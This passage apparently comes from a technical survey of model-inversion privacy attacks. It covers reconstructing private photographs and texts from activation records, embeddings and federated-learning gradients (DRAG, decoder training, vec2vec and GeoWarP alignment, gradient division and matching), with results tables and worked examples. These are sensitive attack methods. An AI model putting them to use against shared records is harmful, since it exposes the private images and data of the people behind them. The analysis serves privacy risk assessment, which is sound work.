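3. Calculate how to change z_t to reduce the mismatch.
4. Remove some noise, and mix the direction from step 3 into the fresh random noise that the generator adds.
5. Add back a little noise and repeat, 16 times at each of 250 noise levels.

The encoder needs the estimate in step 1 because it was trained on clean pictures and gives unreliable activations for noisy ones. The denoising model does most of what R did. The weight on the record in step 4 acts like λ. If it is too high, the picture becomes less realistic, and if it is too low, the attack fails.

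For vision transformers, DRAG compares each token's recorded vector with the guess's vector for that token. It takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. The mismatch is 1 minus the average cosine.

The attacker needs the recorded activations, the encoder's weights and Stable Diffusion, but not a collection of similar pictures. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) argues that DRAG is limited to small models because it needs white-box access. Lei and colleagues had already pointed out that many large systems use a public vision encoder without changing its weights. The objection applies to activations from deep inside a private language model, but not to those recorded from CLIP or DINOv2.

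Lei and colleagues tested DRAG on 30 photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, ten each from MSCOCO (everyday scenes), FFHQ (faces) and ImageNet. GLASS used a face generator for the faces and an ImageNet generator for the rest. The table gives LPIPS for CLIP-ViT-B/16; lower values are better for the attacker.

| Record taken after | rMLE | LM | GLASS | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
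| Layer 3 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| Layer 6 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.047 |
| Layer 9 | 0.513 | 0.214 | 0.431 | 0.097 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.590 | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.186 |

In the first layers, LM, which uses no knowledge of photographs, did better than DRAG. The recorded activations there already determined the picture almost completely, and DRAG's strong prior pulled its result slightly away from the original. DRAG was ahead by layer 6, and at layer 12 only DRAG produced a close reconstruction. DRAG also became less accurate with depth. Its multi-scale SSIM, which compares pictures at several sizes, fell from 0.959 at layer 0 to 0.674 at layer 12.

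The results for the other encoders were similar. At the last layer of DINOv2-Base, DRAG had a multi-scale SSIM of 0.758, and the best other attack had 0.446. The gap was smaller after the last block of CLIP-RN50, where the scores were 0.521 and 0.443. For the transformers, these records contained every token, so we can't tell from these results how well DRAG would work on a single embedding.

Lei and colleagues also compared pictures using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and those scores should be treated with caution. LM's reconstructions from DINOv2's last layer were poor by LPIPS (0.619) but scored 0.888 out of 1 for DINO similarity. Equally poor reconstructions from CLIP's last layer scored only 0.425. A search that matches DINOv2's activations can apparently score well on a closely related network without recovering the photograph. Ho and colleagues found the same weakness in the models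 usually used to evaluate model inversion attacks.

The search is slow because it starts again for every picture. For CLIP-ViT-B/16, a DRAG run took about 33 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for rMLE and 24 for LM. At one photograph per run, a record of 10,000 photographs would take one machine about 230 days. This slows the recovery of a whole collection but does little to protect a particular person whose row the attacker can find.

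### Detail that the record does not contain

The main objection to these results is that a generator can fill gaps with invented detail. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) treats this as unavoidable. Most networks discard some information, so a sharp reconstruction must include detail that the activations don't determine.

An attacker who guesses at missing detail scores worse on pixel measures than one who averages the possibilities. Suppose the record shows that a pixel's value is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chances. An attacker who chooses the average, 0.5, is always off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. An attacker who picks one of the two values at random is right half the time and off by 0.2 otherwise, for an average squared error of 0.02. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels. But averaging produces a blur wherever the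 possible pictures differ.

DRAG's results fit this pattern. Lei and colleagues compared DRAG with a decoder trained to minimise pixel error. At CLIP's last layer, the decoder's blurry pictures had a higher multi-scale SSIM than DRAG's (0.744 against 0.674) but a much worse LPIPS (0.362 against 0.186). DRAG's pictures looked more like the originals, but some of their sharp detail was probably misplaced or wrong.

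An attacker can check a reconstruction by running the encoder on it and comparing the activations with the record. A large mismatch means something is wrong, but a small one doesn't prove that the picture is right. In the two-pixel example, (2, 2) passes the check perfectly. Perera and colleagues ran this check on pictures from several trained decoders. For DINOv3, one decoder's pictures had a PSNR of 15.75 decibels and a cosine distance of 0.063 from the recorded activations. Another's had a PSNR of 21.26 decibels and a distance of 0.148, so the first decoder's pictures matched the record better despite having over three times the squared pixel error.

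For the same reason, steering towards the record doesn't remove invented detail. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) studies diffusion models that restore damaged or incomplete images. It distinguishes visible artefacts from realistic details that the measurements don't support. The realistic details are more dangerous for anyone relying on the result, because the picture alone doesn't show that they are invented.

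False content can also come from sources other than the image prior. Many of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions had large green areas, even when the photographs had none. Their prior treated all colours equally, and the green remained as they weakened the prior, so they attributed the green to the network.

### Changing the prior while keeping the record

One way to tell recovered detail from detail supplied by the prior is to repeat the attack with a prior trained on unrelated images. Detail that still appears probably comes from the recorded activations. Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, but kept faces, everyday scenes and ImageNet pictures as the targets. The encoder was CLIP-ViT-B/16, and the scores are LPIPS.

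| Record taken after | DRAG with Stable Diffusion | DRAG with the bedroom model | rMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| Layer 3 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| Layer 6 | 0.047 | 0.157 | 0.261 |
| Layer 9 | 0.097 | 0.394 | 0.513 |
| Layer 12 | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0.590 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that DRAG is robust, because even with the bedroom model it had the best LPIPS of the attacks at layer 12. But with that model it lost about three-quarters of the standard version's advantage over rMLE at that layer, which suggests that its performance there depended heavily on the choice of model. Up to layer 3 that choice hardly mattered, so the detail must have come from the recorded activations.

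At least part of that lost advantage was real, because LPIPS compares each reconstruction with the original photograph and Stable Diffusion brought the two closer. A model that has learned what dogs look like can often fill in a dog's fur convincingly from a rough outline, but it can't recover the number on the dog's tag unless the recorded activations contain it. The two diffusion models may also differ in general quality, which would account for part of the gap.

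Lei and colleagues also recovered aerial photographs and present this as a test on unfamiliar images. This test is weaker than the bedroom one because Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of web pictures that probably included aerial views. The collection may even have included some of the 30 test photographs, which came from public sources. An attacker trying to recover private photographs couldn't count on such help.

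PFO ran a milder test of the GAN attacks by replacing the CelebA generator with one trained on FFHQ, another collection of faces. PSNR fell by 1.2 decibels at the early split, 2.5 at the middle one and 2.9 at the late one, so the prior again mattered more in later layers. Both generators were trained on faces, so this test can't show how much of each recovered face came from general knowledge of faces.

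Work on image repair also finds that a mismatched prior can be good enough when the measurements contain a lot of information. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) sharpens blurred photographs and fills in missing areas using diffusion models trained on a different kind of image from those being repaired. A randomly initialised generator gave noticeably blurrier results. Zhou and colleagues write that generators trained on real images make the results of model inversion attacks more realistic, but that the attacks still depend on what the attacker has or assumes.

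### Checking that the face belongs to the right person

Researchers can also test a reconstruction by keeping the decoder's prior knowledge the same and changing the data it decodes. *Do You Remember?* (Yu, Zheng and Yu, 2026) trained a diffusion decoder to rebuild facial images from activations inside a language model, and it produced a blurred outline of a face. In a controlled comparison, the same type of decoder produced clear faces from the image codes that went into the language model but only noise from the activations that came out. The paper concludes that the earlier outline may have come from the decoder's general knowledge of faces rather than from the activations.

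They also conclude that the activations contain almost no recoverable visual information, but the failure of one decoder can't prove this. Their comparison does show that a face-like output is poor evidence of recovery when the decoder was trained mainly on faces.

George and colleagues applied the same face-reconstruction methods to embeddings from ArcFace and from general-purpose encoders. How well the methods worked depended on the encoder, so the comparison serves as a similar control.

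*DiffMI* (2025), a diffusion attack on face embeddings, counts a reconstruction as successful only if face recognisers other than the one under attack match it both to the photograph that produced the embedding and to other photographs of the same person. A reconstruction could resemble the original photograph because of its lighting or pose, which usually differ in the other photographs.

GLASS, PFO and DRAG don't include this check. They report pixel errors and measures of visual similarity, and Sun and colleagues found that such measures are weak guides to whether people can recognise a reconstruction. In the CelebA experiments, the generator was trained on photographs of different people from those under attack. The attacks therefore couldn't have succeeded by reproducing a memorised face of the target, but this doesn't establish that a recogniser would accept the reconstructions.

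An attacker without the original photograph can repeat the search from different starting noise. The recorded activations don't determine details that change between runs. Consistent details are more credible, but a skewed prior can produce the same error every time. For example, running PULSE repeatedly on the blurred photograph of Obama might have produced a white man's face on every run.

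## Recovering an image without the encoder's weights

DRAG, GLASS and PFO calculate gradients through the encoder, which requires its weights. An attacker without the weights can train a decoder instead.

### Training a decoder

The attack has three steps:

1. Collect m pairs, each consisting of an image xᵢ and its activations hᵢ.
2. Train a network g to turn activations into images by minimising the average squared error, L(g) = (1/m) Σ ‖g(hᵢ) − xᵢ‖².
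3. Feed the private record to g.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the encoder produced the activations. Training the decoder takes a while, but it can then recover each photograph in a single pass, whereas a DRAG search takes half an hour.

The example images also act as the image prior. Suppose a record contains only the sum of two pixels, 4, and that three-quarters of the attacker's examples with this sum are (3, 1) and the rest are (1, 3). The decoder minimizes the squared error by outputting their average, (2.5, 1.5), which matches none of the examples.

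The main difficulty is getting the pairs, which is easiest with query access.

### Query access

*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) gives the first systematic comparison of attackers with different resources. In collaborative inference, another name for split inference, the attacker controls the server and tries to recover the pictures that a device is processing. The white-box attack is rMLE, the total-variation search used as a baseline in the previous section.

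One of He et al.'s networks classified CIFAR10 pictures, which are 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The table lists the SSIM of the reconstructions when the device runs one, four or six convolutional layers. He et al. treated reconstructions with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

| What the attacker has | 1 layer | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
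| Queries and the network's training images | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Queries and similar photographs | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Queries and random noise | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

When trained on suitable photographs, the decoder did about as well as rMLE, the white-box search, and slightly better after six layers. The decoder had learned from those photographs, whereas rMLE's only image prior was a preference for smooth pictures.

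Random noise was enough to train an almost perfect decoder for activations taken after one layer, but not after four, probably because noise and photographs produce very different activations at that depth. Having the network's own training images helped only a little, so keeping a training set secret gives little protection if the attacker can find similar pictures.

### Pictures sent to a multimodal model

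In a multimodal model such as Google's Gemma 3, an image encoder turns a picture into image tokens, which pass through the layers of a language model along with the text tokens. Systems such as Petals divide these layers among several people's computers, and each computer passes its activations to the next. In *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, published in June 2026, Luo and colleagues tested how much of other people's pictures one participant could recover.

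The attacker runs one block of the network's layers and also uses the system as an ordinary customer. They can send their own pictures through the system and save the activations that reach their block. This gives them pairs of pictures and activations, but not the weights of the earlier layers.

**Finding the image tokens.** The activations are in one list of vectors, some for the picture and some for the text, and the attacker doesn't know where the picture begins. But these models put one special marker before each picture and another after it, and the markers' activations hardly change from one prompt to the next. The attacker therefore saves the markers' vectors from a prompt of their own, finds the closest matches in the victim's list, and takes everything in between. Training a classifier to separate picture vectors from text vectors works poorly, because the two kinds become more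 alike in deeper layers.

This method found all the image tokens at every layer tested in Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 Multimodal and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL. In Meta's Llama 4 Scout, it found 100% of them a quarter of the way through the language model and 92–93% at the last layer, where the vectors for different markers were closer together.

**Recovering pixels patch by patch.** Phi 4 turns a 128 × 128 picture into 545 image tokens of 3,072 numbers each. A decoder that took them all at once would have 1,674,240 inputs and need an enormous number of training pairs. To find a smaller design, Luo and colleagues covered one patch of a picture and checked which activations changed. The token at the same position changed most.

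They therefore trained one small network to turn a single token into a patch of pixels, and used it for every token. It works at two resolutions, a coarse one for overall structure and a fine one for detail. Other networks smooth the joins between patches, merge the two versions and remove noise.

In deeper layers, information about each patch spreads across many tokens, so the patch method works less well. For these layers, Luo and colleagues trained a network to condense all the image tokens into one vector, similar to the one Inception-v3 would produce for the original picture. This vector guides a diffusion model to generate a picture with the same meaning as the original. They first trained the diffusion model on ImageNet photographs, then adapted it using the attacker's pairs.

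The next table shows the patch method's SSIM for photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, rebuilt at 64 × 64 pixels.

| Model | Before the first layer | After a quarter | After half | After three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 0.678 | 0.655 | 0.521 | 0.503 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.596 | 0.527 | 0.548 | 0.522 |

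"Before the first layer" refers to the image tokens as they enter the language model, after the image encoder has processed the picture. The patch method was less accurate at deeper layers but still recovered some of the structure three-quarters of the way through the model.

Luo and colleagues compared the meaning of each original and its reconstruction by measuring the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. On the same photographs, the diffusion method scored between 0.70 and 0.82, and the patch method between 0.50 and 0.74. The diffusion method's pictures generally showed the right kind of thing but got the shapes and arrangement of objects wrong. Two different photographs of a dog on a lawn could also score well, so the diffusion results are better evidence that the activations reveal a picture's subject than the picture itself.

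The number of image tokens mattered most to the patch method. Qwen used only 4 tokens for a 64 × 64 CIFAR10 picture. When Luo and colleagues enlarged the same pictures to 512 × 512, Qwen used 324 tokens for each, and the average pixel error before the first layer fell from 0.121 to 0.066. Enlarging a picture spreads it over more tokens without adding information, and in this case more of the detail survived.

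The text of the prompt made almost no difference, because each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, and the image comes before the text.

Each decoder needed 50,000 pairs. Luo and colleagues estimate that collecting them would cost less than $20 at the prices commercial services charge for processing images. The figure is only a guide to the cost of computation, because services such as OpenAI's don't return activations from inside the model.

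The attacker's pictures also need to resemble the victim's. A decoder trained on celebrity faces did poorly on photographs of animals and objects, especially at deeper layers. Luo and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied training set would help, but they didn't test this.

### A few leaked pairs

An attacker who can't query the encoder might still have a few leaked pairs. Most research on such attackers concerns embeddings of text.

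With query access, these attacks sometimes recover the exact words. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained a decoder on embeddings of web passages and a second network to correct its guesses. After each correction, the attacker gets the new guess's embedding from the encoder and compares it with the target. The attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings.

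Other attacks need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) trains its correction network on the attacker's own encoder and reuses it on other encoders. Zero2Text (2026), which Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte describe in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs no training or leaked pairs. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker learns during the attack how the victim's embeddings relate to embeddings from their own encoder. Both attacks still query the victim's encoder.

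*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) replaced the queries with a small number of leaked pairs. The attacker first uses public text to train a decoder for the attacker's own encoder. This decoder can't decode the victim's embeddings as they are, because two encoders generally arrange their outputs differently, so the fifth number in one encoder's vector has no particular connection to the fifth number in the other's. The attacker uses the leaked pairs to work out how to convert the victim's embeddings into vectors the decoder can use.

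In a small example, each embedding has two numbers. The attacker has two leaked texts and runs them through their own encoder.

| Text | Victim's embedding | Attacker's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both rows fit the rule (a, b) → (b, −a), so the attacker would convert a private embedding of (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) and feed the result to the decoder.

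For real embeddings, let the rows of V be the victim's embeddings of the leaked texts and the rows of A the attacker's embeddings of the same texts. ALGEN chooses the matrix W that makes VW as close as possible to A in squared error:

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA.

If there are fewer pairs than numbers in each vector, many matrices fit equally well, and a generalised inverse gives one of them in a single step.

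Chen and colleagues measured success with Rouge-L, which scores how closely the word sequences in two texts match, from 0 to 100. With 1,000 leaked pairs, the attack scored between 38 and 46, depending on the encoder. The decoder scored 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so the conversion lost relatively little. With a single pair, the attack scored about 10, which Chen and colleagues call partially successful. But random vectors scored 7, so one pair revealed very little.

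The same conversion could let an attacker use an image decoder built for a different encoder. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) uses it with 10,000 alignment samples to recover tags and captions, rather than pictures, from image embeddings.

### A substitute encoder

An attacker with neither queries nor pairs can try to build an encoder that behaves like the hidden one. In the version that He and colleagues tested, the attacker is again the server, which has the later layers of the network. The attacker trains new early layers on labelled photographs, keeping the later layers fixed, until the combined network classifies the photographs correctly. If f₂ is the later part, g the substitute and yᵢ the correct label for photograph xᵢ, the training minimises

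(1/m) Σ CrossEntropy(f₂(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Cross-entropy is a standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The attacker then runs rMLE using the substitute's weights.

He and colleagues' results support their claim that an attacker can recover inputs accurately without knowing or querying the device's part of the network, but only in easy cases. For CIFAR10, an attacker who had similar photographs and knew the design of the hidden layers reached an SSIM of 0.91 from activations recorded after one layer and 0.17 after four. With the wrong design, the scores were 0.16 and 0.05. Handwritten digits were easier to recover, scoring 0.70 after one convolutional layer and 0.32 after two even with the wrong design.

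The method is weak because many different early layers can lead to the same correct labels. The later layers narrow the choice, since they work only with activations arranged in a certain way, but someone who downloads an activation record usually has no private later layers to train against. TEIA, a text attack that Raelijohn and colleagues describe, uses a small set of leaked pairs for the same purpose.

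### The record alone

Without queries, pairs or later layers, the attacker has only the pattern that the vectors form. This pattern can still be useful, because separately trained encoders often place the same inputs close together. Two encoders may both put dogs near wolves and far from cars, even if they represent each animal with different numbers. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that large models become more alike in this respect as they grow. If another encoder's vectors form a similar enough pattern, an attacker can align the two sets without knowing which vectors correspond.

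Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that this can work for text. Their attacker has a large file of embeddings from an unknown encoder and knows only that they came from English text. The attacker embeds other texts with an encoder of their own and trains a network, vec2vec, to translate between the two kinds of embedding. Three of the training goals are:

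- translated embeddings should be hard to distinguish from real ones;
- translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original;
- inputs that are similar before translation should still be similar afterwards.

To test the translations, Jha and colleagues compared each one with 8,192 real embeddings from the target encoder. For the main text encoders, the closest real embedding was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases. They then used an existing inversion method to turn translated embeddings of 50 company emails into text. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that the output revealed information about up to 80% of the emails. The output was rough, though. For example, an email to John listing trades for a particular date became a sentence about "future transactions" and "John G".

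This attack needs many recorded embeddings from the unknown encoder. In one test, the translations were 81% correct with 50,000 embeddings but only 1% correct with 10,000. Results were also worse when one of the encoders was CLIP, ranging from 0% to 72%. CLIP can process images as well as text, but these tests used it only on text.

Training vec2vec was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues averaged over runs instead in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), and vec2vec did little better than chance. They measured the share of candidates that rank closer than the correct match, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. Across ten pairs of text encoders, vec2vec averaged 0.41. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a simpler and more stable method that needs less compute, averaged 0.0003, and Schnaus and colleagues' own method, GeoWarP, averaged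 0.0000.

GeoWarP starts with groups of similar inputs:

1. Sort each set of vectors into 30 clusters.
2. Match the clusters so that the similarities between clusters in one set resemble those in the other as closely as possible. Repeat with different random samples and combine the results.
3. Use the matched clusters to guess which individual vectors correspond.
4. Calculate the rotation that brings the corresponding vectors closest together.
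5. Match the vectors again after the rotation, and alternate between steps 4 and 5.

The method searches for the rotation W and the matching T that minimise Σ Tᵢⱼ‖Wxᵢ − yⱼ‖², where xᵢ and yⱼ are vectors from the two sets and Tᵢⱼ is the weight given to matching them. Starting with clusters helps because alternating between solving for W and T from a random guess usually leads to a wrong answer.

### Has anyone done this with images?

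No published experiment appears to have recovered a private photograph from an activation record alone, without queries, pairs or knowledge of the encoder. Schnaus and colleagues came closest. They trained a diffusion model to generate pictures from averaged DINOv2 patch tokens, then used GeoWarP to translate caption embeddings into DINOv2's space without any matching picture-caption pairs. The generated pictures showed the right broad class and scene but often lacked fine detail. Adding up to 100 matching pairs sharpened individual objects.

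This shows that an image generator can use aligned vectors even when the attacker has no pairs. But the vectors came from captions, so there was no original photograph to recover.

Matching pictures to text is also less reliable than matching text to text. Across 21 combinations of an image encoder and a text encoder, GeoWarP's average score on COCO was 0.154, where lower is better. CLIP, which learned from 400 million matching pictures and captions, scored 0.0006. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of alignment 105 times and counted 68 failures, defined as scores above 0.05. Combining several encoders on each side eliminated the failures and lowered the average score from 0.146 to 0.010. This requires running the same pictures through several image encoders. An attacker can do that with their own pictures, but a record from one encoder supplies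 only one set of vectors for the private pictures.

Aligning two image encoders may well be easier than aligning an image encoder with a text encoder, because both process the same kind of input. A record of patch tokens would also supply over 50,000 vectors from just 200 photographs, at 256 tokens each. But tokens from the same photograph are related, so they may be less useful than the same number of separate embeddings. This attack remains untested.

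An attacker would also have trouble telling whether the alignment had worked. Schnaus and colleagues say there is no reliable way yet to judge from unmatched data whether two sets of vectors are similar enough. Yin and colleagues found that the quantity the search maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong. A generator would also produce convincing pictures even from wrongly aligned vectors.

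Even a perfect alignment would give the attacker only the embedding that their own encoder would have produced. George and colleagues tried to reconstruct faces from such embeddings, and at most 9% of the reconstructions from general-purpose encoders passed as the right person. Those methods are therefore unlikely to produce a recognisable face from a single embedding if it comes from an unknown general-purpose encoder.

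### What changes when the publisher names the encoder

An attacker who knows that a public encoder produced the record no longer faces the difficulties of working from the record alone. They can run a white-box search or generate unlimited image-activation pairs on their own computer, where nobody else can detect or limit the queries.

Researchers who publish activations normally have to name the encoder, its version and the layer so that others can repeat the analysis. They should also describe how they resized and cropped the images, but this description helps an attacker make pairs of images and activations that match the record exactly.

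Withholding the encoder's name gives limited protection, because few encoders are in wide use and many of them can be ruled out by the length of the vectors and the number of tokens per picture. If the record belongs to a live search service, an attacker may be able to identify the encoder from the search results. Raelijohn and colleagues did this for text search services that use public documents. They sent the same query to the service and to each candidate encoder, compared the documents returned, and eliminated the candidates whose results differed. Some queries made of random letters worked well.

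If the publisher trained the encoder privately and releases neither its weights nor query access, the encoder's name alone doesn't help the attacker. A detailed description may help, because the substitute built by He and colleagues worked much better when the attacker knew the design of the hidden layers. Many journals and funders encourage researchers to release their code and trained weights, and releasing these for a private encoder gives the attacker white-box access.

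## What activations and gradients saved during training give away

During training, the software computes activations for every image and a gradient for every batch, and it may occasionally save a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint. Anything that people save or send from this process is a training trace. Some training methods require sending these numbers to someone else.

| Way of training | What leaves the computer that holds the images | Who sees it |
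|---|---|---|
| Federated learning: several parties train copies of one network on their own data | Gradients or updated weights | The central server that combines them |
| Split learning: one party has the early layers and another the late ones | Activations | The party with the late layers |
| Decentralised training: many computers hold a few layers each | Activations | The computer with the next layers |
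| One organisation trains alone | Nothing, unless it shares its logs or checkpoints | Whoever receives them |

Activations and gradients saved during training are computed from training images, and the risk of exposing training data has already affected a real project. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights each provider sent might expose patients' information, and the project did not continue beyond the pilot.

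A passive attacker only reads the trace. Researchers call a server that does this "honest-but-curious". An active attacker also interferes with training, for example by altering the network so that the trace reveals more. Someone who downloads a published trace can only be passive, because training is over.

### Dividing one gradient by another

In a fully connected layer, every unit uses every input. Unit i computes zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where x is the layer's input, wᵢ is the unit's list of weights and bᵢ is its bias, a constant that it adds. Let L be the network's error on the image, and let δᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ be the rate at which the error changes as zᵢ rises. Raising one weight slightly changes zᵢ in proportion to the input it multiplies, and raising the bias changes zᵢ by the same amount. Therefore

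∂L/∂wᵢ = δᵢx and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ.

Dividing a unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient, δᵢ, gives the layer's input x exactly. The attacker needs only one unit for which δᵢ isn't zero, and can do this without an image prior, a search or the weights.

Suppose the image has two pixels, x = (0.2, 0.8), and some unit has δ = 0.5. The table also shows a second image, (0.6, 0.4), for which the same unit has δ = 0.25.

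| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | (0.10, 0.40) | 0.50 | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Second image | (0.15, 0.10) | 0.25 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Both in one batch | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.75 | (0.33, 0.67) |

When the batch contains both images, the ratio is two-thirds of the first image plus one-third of the second. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them doesn't change the ratio, because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same number.

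Checkpoints can reveal gradients too. Plain gradient descent changes every weight and bias by its gradient times a fixed step size. An attacker with two consecutive checkpoints can therefore divide the change in a unit's weights by the change in its bias, which cancels the step size and leaves the ratio of their gradients. This fails with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's change separately. Checkpoints are also usually many steps apart, so the difference between them combines updates from many batches.

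The ratio recovers the layer's input, which is the original image only if the layer is the first in the network. The only fully connected layer in ResNet-50 is the last one, so dividing its gradients gives the 2,048 numbers of the final vector. The attacker then has an activation record and can try to invert it. *ARES* (2026) first solves for the activations that enter a fully connected layer and then rebuilds the images from them. A team that trains a small classifier on embeddings of private photographs exposes those embeddings to the same kind of attack if it shares the gradients, because the embeddings are the classifier's input.

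The division doesn't work directly on the first layer of most image networks. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so its gradient is a sum over all of them. The first layer of ViT-B/16 also applies one set of weights to all 196 patches, so the division returns a blend of the patches even when the batch contains a single photograph.

### Units that respond to only one image

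When ReLU sets a unit to zero for an image, δ = 0 and the image adds nothing to that unit's gradient. If only one image in the batch activates the unit, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that image, however large the batch.

In *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) worked out how many of these exclusive units are enough to reconstruct a batch. Their attack works on fully connected ReLU networks if every image has at least two exclusive units in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each earlier one. The attacker needs two in the last layer because they are identified by comparing units. Each unit there has one weight for every class, and for an exclusive unit the ratio between the gradients of two such weights depends on the image but not on the unit. When two units have the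 same ratios, the attacker can infer that they are exclusive to the same image.

Pan and colleagues tested batches of eight images that met this condition, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, their attack recovered every label and reached a PSNR of 48 decibels, compared with 12.5 for the best earlier method. Training the network for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, did not affect reconstruction quality.

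How often real batches meet the condition depends on the network and the data. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, over 60% of randomly chosen batches of eight retinal scans met it. Pan and colleagues report a PSNR of 35 decibels for batches of 128 faces, but they had slightly altered those photographs so that the batch would meet the condition. That result therefore shows only how well the attack works on a suitable batch.

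They also proved that the images sometimes cannot be uniquely recovered. If no image has an exclusive unit in the first layer, and the batch contains more images than that layer has units, infinitely many other batches produce the same gradient. In one example with eight images and seven units, they changed the images beyond recognition while altering the gradient by only about one part in a hundred million. An attacker would have to use an image prior to choose among such batches, but layers this narrow are rare in practice.

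In cases between these two, an attacker can often use one recovered image to recover the next. In the two-pixel example, suppose another unit responds only to the second image and so reveals (0.6, 0.4). The attacker calculates what this image contributed to the first unit, (0.15, 0.10) and 0.25, and subtracts it from the batch gradient. This leaves (0.10, 0.40) and 0.50, and dividing the pair by 0.50 gives the first image, (0.2, 0.8).

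*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes the strongest passive attack so far. The attack subtracts each recovered image's contribution from the gradient, which can leave other units with only one unrecovered image. It then recovers those images and repeats the process through the batch. It works out each recovered image's label from the bias gradients, and a good fit confirms that the result is a real training image and not a blend. From a single gradient, the attack exactly recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

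The best earlier passive method, *SPEAR++* (2025), relies on the fact that every unit's weight gradient is a mixture of the same few images and that ReLU produces many zeros. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, it works on batches of at most about 65 images when the first layer has 1,000 units.

An attacker may not need to know the batch size. In tests on a small fully connected network, *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) found that a moderate overestimate of the batch size often did no harm to the reconstructions, but an underestimate generally made them worse.

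These results depend on the network's design. The 2026 attack works only if the first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU, which rules out standard ResNets and vision transformers. Pan and colleagues extended their own attack to convolutional networks that end in several fully connected layers. The extended attack recovers the activations that enter those layers, then searches for pictures that match them. On VGG-13, a close relative of VGG19, the PSNR was 28 decibels for skin-cancer photographs and 17.6 for ImageNet photographs.

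### Gradient matching

For other deep networks, attackers use a search much like the white-box search on activations. They start with a guess, calculate the gradient it would have produced in training, and adjust the pixels until that gradient resembles the saved one. Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis (2022), in *Beyond Gradients*, trace the method to a 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues, which worked on small pictures and shallow networks. Geiping and colleagues then extended it to 224 × 224 pictures and ResNets by minimising

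1 − ⟨g(x′), g*⟩ / (‖g(x′)‖ ‖g*‖) + α TV(x′),

where g* is the saved gradient, g(x′) is the gradient for the guess x′, and TV is total variation. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the search matches their direction and ignores their length.

The attacker needs the weights that the gradient was computed with. A federated server has them because it sent them out, but someone reading a published trace needs the matching checkpoint. The attacker also needs the label, which is usually easy to find. For a single image, the bias gradient for each class in a classifier's last layer is the probability the network gave that class, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative bias gradient.

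Measurements in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) show that larger batches and larger pictures both make this search harder, because they add unknowns while the gradient stays the same length. A batch of 64 ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels has over 9.6 million pixel values. The paper also derives an upper limit on the error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixel values. The proof assumes that the search has a single lowest point with no other dips to get stuck in, which isn't true of deep networks, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

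Deeper networks were also harder to attack. A single picture sent through ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 sent through ResNet-18.

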